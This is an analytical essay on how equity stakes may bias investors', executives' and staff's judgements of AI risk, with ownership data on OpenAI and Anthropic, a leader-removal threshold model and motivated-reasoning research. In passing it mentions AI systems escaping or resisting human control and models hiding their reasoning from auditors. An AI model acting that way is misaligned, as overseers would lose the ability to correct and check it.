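# Financial Stakes and the Judgement of AI Risk by Investors and Executives

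## What the claim says and whom it concerns

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and are known as frontier AI companies. Their systems could cause harm, from helping criminals to escaping human control, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Many of the people who see these systems most closely also grow richer when the companies do well, and critics have long suspected that this distorts their judgement. The suspicion matters because boards, regulators and voters rely on what these people tell them when deciding whether to replace a chief executive, hold back a product or pass a law.

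The claim concerns stakeholders, meaning investors, executives, business partners and employees whose wealth or position depends on an AI company's success. Employees are included when they hold equity (shares or rights to shares). The best-known case is OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. People close to Altman privately questioned whether he should be trusted with the technology, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). An opposing suspicion is that companies talk up the danger because alarm brings them attention or favourable rules. Both the claim and this suspicion assume that a stake can shape what a person thinks or says about risk.

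### The argument in steps

1. A stakeholder gains if the company keeps growing, and a change of leadership or plans puts that growth in doubt. He therefore has a reason to want continuity, with the present leaders and plans staying in place.
2. Safety worries are among the grounds on which a board or a government might disturb continuity. So he also has a reason to want those worries to be mistaken.
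3. Wanting a conclusion can change how a person looks for evidence and weighs it, without his noticing. He can come to believe quite sincerely that the worries are overblown.
4. Such a person would offer reassurance if the danger were small, and might well offer it if the danger were large. His reassurance therefore tells a listener less than the same words from someone with nothing to gain.

The conclusion leaves open whether the worries are overblown, since a shareholder can want something to be true and be right about it. It also holds if step 3 fails in a particular case, because a person who knowingly slants what he says supplies weak evidence too. Step 1 is less secure than it looks, because a catastrophe would ruin shareholders along with everyone else, and an owner who thinks that far ahead has some reason to want early warning. Step 3 is only the claim that wishes can shape beliefs,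 and how much they do so has to be measured.

Yampolskiy (2021) made an early version of the argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the reasons people give for dismissing AI danger. He wrote that someone whose career, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe or need outside review. He borrowed Upton Sinclair's remark that a man struggles to understand a thing when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Yampolskiy is firmly on the worried side, and he treated the conflict as obvious and did not try to measure it. He was also careful to call the sceptics smart and ethical, which fits the argument better than the tone in which the accusation is usually made.

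### Why a conflict of interest accuses nobody

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) describes it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A doctor's role makes the patient's welfare the primary interest. The secondary interest might be a fee from a drug company, promotion or fame. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count, not because it corrupts more than ambition does.

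Under this definition, the doctor can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, treats a conflict as present whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone. Finding a conflict is a judgement about a person's situation, not their character. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from cases involving it, and people don't take this as an admission of bias.

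People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should look at their record, or at the quality of the decision itself. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would intrude on private lives. They add that most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it is sound, and that even experts may be unable to do so until the damage has occurred.

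The scheme fits AI companies imperfectly. It has long been settled in medicine that the patient comes first, but a venture capitalist owes his duty to the people whose money he invests, and no professional code requires him to put public safety ahead of returns. Thompson's concept applies to him mainly when he presents himself to the public or to lawmakers as a judge of the danger. It applies more clearly to executives, directors and safety researchers, whose work includes judging the danger on behalf of others. Even for them, the law makes the ranking of interests less clear. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which the company registered its shares for public sale, explains that a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated public purpose. A director is therefore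 doing his job when he gives shareholders' financial interests some weight, and the conflict begins when his own holding adds to that weight or biases his estimate of the danger.

### Belief, statement and decision

A financial stake can affect what a stakeholder believes about a danger, what he says about it or what he decides to do, and it can affect any one of these without changing the others. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (September 2026) described how Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each argued in public for slowing AI development while their companies went on competing. The continued competition doesn't show that either man disbelieved his own warning, because someone can think a race dangerous and also think that dropping out alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. The warnings also don't prove that safety governed what either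 company did.

Statements also vary with the audience. Two days after Anthropic filed its registration statement, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that the filing mentions existential risk, the danger to humanity's survival, only briefly, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's readiness to pay for safety. If he is right, investors received a calmer account than readers of Amodei's essays did. That difference would not settle which account was closer to Amodei's own view. A registration statement follows legal conventions, so its flat wording is poor evidence of anyone's state of mind.

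A false statement that benefits the speaker can have two explanations. In motivated reasoning, the speaker reaches a conclusion partly because he wants it, but believes he followed the evidence. In strategic misstatement, he says something he does not believe. Yampolskiy's paper contains examples of both. He describes tobacco and oil companies that reassured the public, and says the oil companies knew better. He also describes motivated reasoners who reject news about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) because it threatens their self-worth, an interest unrelated to owning shares.

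A strategic misstater and a motivated reasoner can look identical from outside. But the misstater's private messages should contradict his public ones, and he should hesitate to bet his own money or safety on what he claims. A motivated reasoner says the same thing in public and in private, and may bet heavily on it. The two call for different remedies, because penalties for lying can deter the misstater but not someone who thinks he is telling the truth.

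The word "rational" causes a related confusion, because it can mean choosing what serves one's goals (instrumental rationality) or believing what the evidence supports (epistemic rationality). An investor might estimate the danger correctly, expect most of the harm to fall on strangers, and back the present management anyway. He would be rational in both senses, and could be criticised only on moral grounds. His support for the chief executive would not be evidence of how large the danger is. A founder who has talked himself into thinking the danger is negligible may hold an unsupported belief that still serves him well, since conviction helps in recruiting staff and raising money. So the claim that continuity is the rational choice for stakeholders can be true even if their view of the risk is false.

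### Who holds what

Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia own part of OpenAI. Before the company restructured in October 2025, any profit beyond 100 times an investor's original investment went to the nonprofit that controlled it. The restructuring abolished that cap, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and investors and employees now hold ordinary equity. Investors now gain from any increase in the company's value, even after their returns pass the old cap.

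SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has tied itself even more closely to OpenAI. It funded its latest $10 billion investment, paid on 1 October 2026, with bonds issued the month before, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank owes that debt whatever happens to OpenAI. Its shareholders are exposed too. On 20 November, the stock fell by as much as 16.58% in a wider technology sell-off, as EconoTimes reported in *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

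Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have several stakes. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic, supply its computing power, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models of their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the details from the final prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic acknowledges conflicts of interest with these partners in the prospectus, though the ones it describes are commercial, such as a supplier learning a rival's prices. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, so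 the two companies cannot vote on Anthropic's leadership.

Rising valuations also increase the partners' reported profits. Between January and September 2026 Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, and Lichtenberg attributed most of that to Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing cloud partner, recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). A year earlier the same investment had produced a loss.

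Among individuals, Anthropic's seven co-founders have especially large stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found nearly identical holdings of about 240 million shares each in the company's filing. At the IPO price of $83, and before any sales in the offering, each holding is worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price costs each co-founder about $2 billion. They have promised to give most of this wealth away, which weakens the motive of personal comfort, but they still have more to give when the shares rise. A chief executive also risks dismissal, however many shares he owns.

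| Holder | Stake | Size in money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% of OpenAI (March 2026) | $11.8 billion paid in, of $13 billion promised | om.co |
| SoftBank | about 13% of OpenAI (October 2026) | $64.6 billion paid in | EconoTimes |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic (November 2026) | worth about $161 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic (November 2026) | worth about $147 billion | Lichtenberg |
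| Each Anthropic co-founder | about 240 million shares (September 2026) | worth about $20 billion at $83 a share | Lichtenberg |

Amazon's line understates its interest. It also holds notes that would lift its share of Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all.

Ordinary employees' stakes are harder to count. At the time of OpenAI's restructuring, staff and investors other than Microsoft together owned around 47% of the company. Safety researchers have stakes too. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), is one of the company's seven co-founders and holds about 243 million shares, which complicates any plan to rely on safety staff as a neutral check. However, the trustees who generally elect a majority of Anthropic's board are supposed to be "financially disinterested".

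The holders with the largest stakes in dollars are not necessarily the most likely to be biased. The National Academies' chapter recommends comparing a financial interest with what people in that position normally earn, then considering how close and lasting the relationship is and how much discretion the person has. Amazon's stake is eight times a co-founder's, but Amazon has other large businesses. An engineer with a few million dollars in unsold shares may depend on the company's success more than either, but would have far less say over what it does.

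### Why AI risk leaves bias more room

Most business judgements are soon tested. A manager who talks himself into an overly optimistic sales forecast finds out he was wrong within a quarter or two, and if he keeps doing it he loses money or his job. Judgements about catastrophic AI risk are seldom tested so quickly. Yampolskiy pointed out that the systems that worry people most do not yet exist, so nobody can test them for safety. Evidence from present models is real but indirect, and a person can read a worrying result as an early sign of disaster or as a fault that engineers will fix.

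Years without an AI catastrophe provide little evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one person puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 100. Five years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 99.5% on the low estimate and about 95% on the high one. Although the estimates differ tenfold, five such years are only about 1.05 times as probable on the low estimate. The more optimistic person could therefore be badly wrong for a long time without seeing strong evidence of it. Narrower questions, such as whether a model will help plan an attack, can be tested today, which leaves less room for wishful thinking.

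Outsiders also see only part of the evidence, because the companies hold the unreleased models and most of the test results. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that models were revealing less about how they reach their answers and that thousands of partly autonomous AI agents would make real-time auditing extremely difficult. Independent evaluators, who assess a company's models without a stake in the result, could give outsiders more of the evidence, but Mills also found doubts about how close some of them are to the industry and about the investors and funders they share with it. The people who know most about the danger therefore often have something to lose, and a listener who ignores them for that reason discards much of the evidence.

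## Why a financial stake favours keeping the leadership

Even an investor who judges the danger correctly may back the present management, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on strangers. The level of danger at which such an investor would want a leader removed depends on how much the investor would lose from the removal and how much from a catastrophe.

### A threshold for removing the leader

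Let S be the value of the holder's stake, and c the share of it that he loses if the leader goes. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if the leader stays minus the probability under a successor. Let h be the harm, expressed in money, that the holder would personally suffer in a catastrophe, apart from losing the stake.

Removal costs him cS. Keeping the leader gives him an extra chance q of losing both S and h. Removal is therefore better for him only if

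q(S + h) > cS, which is the same as q > cS / (S + h).

For an investor with S = $100 million, c = 0.4 and h = $10 million, removal costs $40 million and a catastrophe costs $110 million, so he favours removal only if q is above 40/110, or about 36%. These inputs, like the others in this example, are invented to illustrate the formula.

The same calculation can be made for society as a whole. Suppose the company is worth $86 billion, roughly investors' valuation of OpenAI in late 2023, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. With the same c, removing the leadership costs $34.4 billion and a catastrophe costs $1.086 trillion, so the threshold is about 3%.

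| Who is choosing | Loss if the leader goes | Loss in a catastrophe | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with $100 million | $40 million | $110 million | about 36% |
| Employee with $2 million | $0.8 million | $12 million | about 7% |
| Investor who will have sold by then | $40 million | $10 million | none below 100% |
| Society | $34.4 billion | $1.086 trillion | about 3% |

When q is between 3% and 36%, society would gain from removing the leader but the investor would lose, so the investor and the public can want opposite things even if they agree on every fact. At q = 10%, keeping the leader costs the investor an expected $11 million, while removal would cost him $40 million. Keeping the leader costs society an expected $109 billion or so, three times the cost of removal.

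For a given c, the threshold depends only on the ratio of h to S. The employee's threshold is lower because his life and health are worth five times his shares, while the investor's are worth a tenth of his shares. The investor has fifty times as much in shares, but h is the same for both.

The formula leaves out the danger that would remain under a successor. If that danger is p, the cost of removal falls to (1 − p)cS, because the holder might have lost the stake anyway. At p = 10%, the investor's threshold falls from 36% to 33%. Society's threshold is a rougher estimate. It may be below 3%, because when staff and customers move to a rival, much of what the company loses is not lost to society. Society's threshold rises with the company's value, so the conflict between investor and society is widest when the possible harm is much larger than that value. For a company worth $1 trillion, with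 the same c and the same outside harm, society's threshold would be 20%.

### How much a departure costs

Everything in the example scales with c, and nobody can observe c before a leader goes. The SpaceX prospectus of May 2026 suggests that c can be large. Elon Musk's rocket company is relevant here because it attributes 93% of its potential market to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). SpaceX tells investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, in a passage quoted by Moneywise, and that losing him could disrupt its management, plans and customer relations. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the company has no key-person insurance, which would pay it if it lost him.

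Investors who think c is high may welcome a leader whom nobody can restrain. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) described this attitude among Musk's admirers in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* and argued that even they should worry about the lack of restraint.

A prospectus is meant to list everything that might go wrong, and SpaceX gave no figure for the loss. A leader can also lower a company's value. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Dario Amodei's reputation among its business risks. If removing a leader would raise the share price, c is negative, and a selfish investor wants the removal even if the leader adds no danger.

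### Harm that falls on other people

The $1 trillion of outside harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide, so society's calculation includes it but the investor's does not. Companies have the least reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and many harms from AI fall on third parties. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that deploy AI agents without verifying what they do, because these companies keep the gains while society bears the wider risk.

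Courts can make the company bear some of this cost by awarding damages, but only up to a limit. Dari Mattiacci (2003) traced the limit to two sources, the injurer's own assets and the law. A company cannot pay more than it has, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts to victims.

Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, spending x on care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer who has assets y below L and is liable for every accident minimises x + p(x)y instead, so he takes less care, and with few enough assets he takes none. He may also take up an activity he should have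 avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing, so care removes liability rather than just slightly lowering the chance of having to pay. Shavell showed that such a rule can produce the right level of care even from someone who could not pay for all the harm. This helps only if a court can determine what proper care is, which is difficult for a technology whose worst failures have not happened yet.

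According to Che and Spier, taxi and livery accidents in New York rose by 41% during the 1990s, and many of the injured, often bystanders, could not collect the damages courts had awarded them.

AI companies are much richer than taxi owners. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them would be bankrupted by a $20 billion claim, chosen as about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, but many start-ups could not. This surprised him because he had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and he concluded that competition and overconfidence mattered more.

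His doubts about Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, are out of date. According to Mowshowitz, the company now has about $131 billion in cash, enough to pay such a claim six times over, but a $1 trillion claim would be more than seven times that amount. In a passage Nolan quoted, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Limited liability therefore distorts decisions about the largest disasters far more than decisions about ordinary accidents.

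### Bets with other people's losses

Limited liability can also make a gamble attractive in its own right. Jensen and Meckling (1976) considered an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and borrows $100 million. He has a strong incentive to choose projects that would pay enormously if they succeeded, even if success is unlikely, because he keeps most of the gains and the lenders bear most of the losses.

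In a hypothetical case, a firm owes $80 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one will bring in $100 million, leaving $20 million for shareholders. The risky one will bring in either $160 million or $20 million with equal probability, an average of $90 million. It leaves shareholders with either $80 million or nothing, an average of $40 million. On average, the risky project brings in $10 million less, but shareholders gain $20 million by choosing it because lenders lose $30 million. Economists call such a choice risk-shifting.

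Jensen and Meckling stressed that lenders who foresee the owner's gamble can protect themselves by lending less or insisting on terms that restrict it, so the owner ends up paying for the conflict of interest. The people an AI catastrophe would hurt never agreed to a price for the risk and have no contract with the company to enforce. Shareholders may therefore favour a leader who takes bigger chances, even when the average result is worse once everybody's losses are counted.

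### Selling before the danger arrives

An investor who expects to sell before any catastrophe does not expect to lose his stake in one. He weighs a loss of $40 million now, from removing the leadership, against an expected later loss of q times $10 million. He would prefer removal only if the probability q were above 400%, which is impossible. Whenever cS is larger than h, he will prefer to keep the leadership however likely the catastrophe is.

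Early holders do get chances to sell. In Anthropic's IPO, existing stockholders offered shares alongside the company's own, according to its registration statement. Executives can also have short time horizons. Trout cited research on dangerous industries finding that managers hold their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so preventing very rare accidents benefits them little.

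Selling passes the danger to the buyer, but an informed buyer will pay less. If the price fully reflected a 10% chance of ruin, the seller would bear that loss even though he sold early. He avoids it only if buyers underestimate the danger, so he has another reason to dislike safety warnings, which might lower the price before he sells.

### When everyone else would leave

So far c has been a fixed number, but it depends on what other people do. An AI company's value lies largely in its staff, and staff can leave together. Non-compete clauses, which would stop them from joining a rival, are void in California. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after Altman's firing, and Trout gave the California rule as a reason why the threat was credible.

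Suppose each employee has $2 million in shares, values the harm a catastrophe would do him at $10 million, and believes that the leader adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If he expects colleagues to stay after a removal, c might be only 0.1. His threshold is then below 2%, so he favours removal. If he expects them to leave, c might be 0.8. His threshold then rises to about 13%, so he wants the leader back. These expectations tend to be self-fulfilling, so the same people, with the same opinion of the danger, could accept the removal or reverse it depending on what they think the others will do.

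Signing a letter of support is an even easier choice. One signature among hundreds hardly affects who runs the company, and therefore hardly affects the signer's risk of catastrophe. But it may well affect his standing with colleagues and with a leader who could soon return. If he expects most others to sign, signing is his best choice whatever he privately thinks about safety. Investors can strengthen that expectation by offering money only if the leader returns, as Thrive Capital reportedly did with its planned purchase of OpenAI shares. Nearly everyone may then sign only because they expect the others to.

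### Would they not die too?

One objection is that executives and investors would die in a human extinction along with everyone else, so no amount of equity could make them indifferent to it. Some insiders do act on that fear. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%.

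In the formula, the objection means that h is very large. Rearranging it shows that the holder favours removal if h is greater than S(c/q − 1). With c still at 0.4, h would have to exceed these values.

| Stake | q = 25% | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1.2 million | $6 million | $78 million |
| $100 million | $60 million | $300 million | $3.9 billion |
| $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion | $780 billion |

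For the employee the objection is strong. Someone who would want at least $10,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death values his life at $10 million or more at that rate, which is enough for the objection to hold at q = 10%. The objection is also stronger for a founder with $20 billion than it looks from the table. People who accept small risks for little money may refuse a one-in-four chance of death at any price, so h rises steeply as q grows. A founder's last $10 billion also changes his life much less than his first $10 million did. When the leader adds tens of percentage points to the chance of extinction, fear for his own life should outweigh the stake for almost any holder. If the leader adds only one percentage point, an investor with $100 million would have to value his survival at several billion dollars for that fear to outweigh his stake, and many wouldn't.

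The objection also applies only if the disaster would harm the holder. A cyberattack on hospitals or an attack with a biological weapon could kill many thousands of strangers and leave him unharmed, in which case h stays small. Human extinction would kill him, but it would also kill eight billion other people. If each life is valued at $10 million, society's threshold falls below one in a million, so a holder who acts only to save himself will still tolerate far more danger than the public should.

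The total danger from AI is also different from the danger added by keeping the current leadership. Nolan reported that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei could hold that view and still believe that his own departure would make things worse, because rivals would go on building and a less careful person might replace him. That would make q negative. Trout argued that industry leaders appear to sincerely believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's fate. Fear of extinction gives someone who believes this and trusts his own side a reason to keep the current leadership.

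Expert surveys cannot determine the size of q either. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 kinds of risk, and above 10% for five of them. These estimates cover the danger as a whole, and it is much harder to estimate how much of it depends on one chief executive.

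### Costs that pull the other way

Companies also have financial reasons to be careful. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider invests in safety to earn the higher fee, and competition among those businesses generally increases this investment. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, where most victims would not be customers and could not reward the provider for preventing the harm.

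Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found a similar pattern in what companies published. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None were about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. The count is now old and leaves out unpublished research, but companies had an obvious commercial reason to do the work they published most.

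Reputation is another reason to avoid accidents. A company known for safety can recruit and sell more easily, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out, and an accident would damage that reputation. A major accident would also hurt every other AI company, which Trout compared to the effect of the Three Mile Island accident on nuclear power. This weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company that cuts corners bears only part of the damage. But the rewards for speed are very large. Mills cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which the companies will have to earn back.

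Lawsuits matter most for harms small enough for the company to pay for. Limited liability does not protect an executive from prison, so a real prospect of conviction under criminal penalties, which Mills listed among the checks that optimists rely on, raises h directly. It would have little effect on an outside investor who had broken no law.

An investor who owns a share of the whole market has the interests closest to society's. Suppose an investor has the same $100 million in the company, about 0.12% of it, and also owns 0.12% of every other listed company. If half of the $1 trillion in outside harm fell on those other companies, he would lose about $580 million on them, and his threshold would drop from 36% to about 6%. It could fall further, because he would also own part of any listed rival that gained the company's business. His calculation would still leave out deaths and other losses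 that don't affect share prices.

Such an investor may have little power to act on his preference. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a share that carries no right to profits, and the trustees elect a majority of the board. A public shareholder who concluded that the leaders were too dangerous could sell his shares but could not vote them out.

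## How a preferred conclusion becomes a sincere belief

In the worked example above, the investor with $100 million wants the leader removed only if q, the danger that the leader adds, exceeds about 36%. The calculation took his estimate of q as given. He would back the leader whether he put q at 2% or at 30%, but 2% is much more comfortable to believe. If that comfort pulls his estimate down, he will sincerely understate the danger to a board or a regulator.

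Psychologists once assumed that people believe what they want to believe, but in the 1970s many came to doubt it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) responded with an account of how a wish could influence reasoning and the limits of that influence.

### Building a case for the wanted answer

According to Kunda, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They accept it only if they can build a justification that would convince a dispassionate observer, but their wish affects how they build it.

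People look for support for a preferred conclusion partly in their own memories. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them all to recall their own past behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it first. In a second study, people led to value introversion were quicker to recall introverted behaviour and slower to recall extraverted behaviour.

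A person who prefers a conclusion can also construct new beliefs to support it. Someone who hopes to do well at university may work out why his personality suits academic life, without realising that he knows things that point the other way.

People can resist unwelcome evidence when others supply it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes an experiment in which Eil and Rao gave people several rounds of objective information about how they ranked for intelligence or looks, and rewarded them for estimating their rank accurately. After good news, people revised their estimates by roughly as much as probability theory requires. After bad news, they revised them too little, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The asymmetry disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank no longer reflected a person's intelligence or looks.

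People can adopt a preferred conclusion only if the case for it looks defensible, which limits how far their beliefs can move. Extraverts who learned that introversion was an advantage then saw themselves as less extraverted, but still as much more extraverted than introverts saw themselves. In an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people who had told someone else that a boring task was "very enjoyable" afterwards rated it at only 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5.

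People don't notice this bias in themselves because they see only the case they built, not the one they would have built with different hopes. An AI executive who wants safety worries to be mistaken might remember the product launches that went well despite critics' warnings, or theorize that releasing models gradually makes them safer. He might ask whether an alarming test was artificial but not think to ask the same about a reassuring one. Each of these thoughts could be correct, and a colleague who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in the evidence he didn't look for and the questions he didn't ask.

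### Why vague questions are easier to bend

Most people rate themselves above average on many good qualities. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, whose work Kunda reviewed, found that they do this more for ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than for unambiguous ones. People can define sensitivity as whatever they are good at. When the experimenters asked people to use a specific definition, the tendency weakened.

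"Safe" is ambiguous in the same way. An executive may judge his company's safety by how often its models refuse criminal requests, while a critic may judge it by whether anyone could stop a model that resisted control. Both can be right by their own definitions. Uncertain evidence leaves similar room for wishful thinking. If the evidence fairly allows any value of q between 1% and 20%, a stakeholder can settle on 1% and still defend that estimate to a dispassionate observer. If better tests narrowed the range to between 8% and 10%, wishful thinking could shift his estimate by at most two points before he had to dispute the tests themselves.

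### What a convenient error costs the person who makes it

A belief like this can still be instrumentally rational. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, proposed a model in which people consume irrational beliefs like any other pleasant thing, and consume more of them when they personally lose little by being wrong. Caplan used the model to explain why political and religious beliefs combine systematic error with great certainty. A voter who is wrong about economics gets practically the same government as he would if he were right, so he loses almost nothing by his mistake.

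The investor with $100 million loses nothing by being wrong over a wide range of estimates. Mistaking 30% for 2% doesn't change what he does unless he also uses the estimate to decide when to sell. The employee with $2 million in shares has a threshold of about 7%, so an error could lead him to support the wrong side. If q is really 10%, removal would leave him $400,000 better off on average. But if his opinion has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding the matter, his mistake costs him an expected $40, which is probably less than he would pay to avoid arguing with his colleagues for a month. For a director with the same shares and a one-in-four chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected cost is $100,000. Caplan's theory therefore predicts more wishful thinking among staff and outside investors than among directors who stand to lose from a wrong decision.

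Critics of Caplan object that people may simply not know better. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* argues that his later book, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, assumes without evidence that voters choose bad policies knowingly. The objection has some force for AI too, since an employee who has never read the case for worry may dismiss it without any motive to do so. It is weaker for senior people at AI companies, who have usually heard that case many times.

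Caplan's believer escapes the consequences of his error, but in another kind of model people bear the consequences and can still be better off, because they enjoy looking forward to a good future. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) assumes that people hold the beliefs that give them the most satisfaction on average, given both the pleasure of optimism and the worse decisions it causes. It shows that some optimism nearly always leaves them better off, because when the bias is small, the pleasure grows in proportion to it, while the harm from worse decisions grows roughly with its square.

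Suppose, using invented figures, that each percentage point by which someone underestimates a danger gives him comfort worth $200, and that an underestimate of b points costs him $10 × b² in bad decisions. An error of one point gives him $200 of comfort and costs $10. An error of 10 points gives him the largest net gain, with $2,000 of comfort at a cost of $1,000. At 20 points, the comfort and the cost are both $4,000. Small errors cost little because he starts from the decision that is best for him, and decisions close to the best one are nearly as good.

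That reasoning covers only his own losses. A company owner who ignores harm to outsiders already takes less care than they would like, so every further cut in care, even the first, hurts them roughly in proportion to its size. A degree of optimism that does the owner almost no harm can therefore harm other people a good deal.

The belief is an epistemic failure, however well it serves the believer, because comfort is not evidence that the danger is small. If the danger were greater, he would have just as much reason to play it down, and probably more. His estimate therefore does not rise and fall with the danger, as a well-founded estimate would. Someone else who relies on it adopts his error without getting the comfort or the profits.

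### People who argued for sides they had not chosen

Experiments can test whether a role changes beliefs by assigning the role at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same case materials, but some pairs learned their roles before reading and others only afterwards. Everyone then said what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award, with money at stake for accuracy.

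The experiment had 94 participants. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares its results with those of similar work. When people knew their side before reading, the gap between plaintiff and defendant over what was fair was about $26,000 wider than when they learned it afterwards, and the gap between their predictions of the judge's award was about $25,500 wider. Both differences were large for a psychology experiment, at roughly one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found effects about half that size.

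Everyone had a side to defend by the time they negotiated, so the extra disagreement must have arisen while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively and that it causes negotiations to fail. Some of Kunda's evidence, from experiments by Tetlock, fits this explanation. People who expected to justify their judgement to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. An AI executive is usually in the position that produces more bias, because he has already owned his shares for years when a new safety result reaches him.

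The lawsuit was fictitious, and its participants had no special skill in weighing arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues studied people with that skill at four international debating competitions. Organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, and offered prizes for accurate answers about facts that would help one side. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. For that motion, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

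Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After the 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion thought factual claims that supported it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated the chance of winning for teams arguing for the motion in other rooms about 6 points higher than their opponents did. That question excluded their own debate, so confidence in their own skill could not explain the difference.

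Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views together. After the debate, the gap over facts was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8, although debaters could now list more arguments for the opposing side. About four-fifths of the 5-point gap over facts remained the next day. When debaters divided a sum between charities, their side made no clear difference before the debate and only a small one after it.

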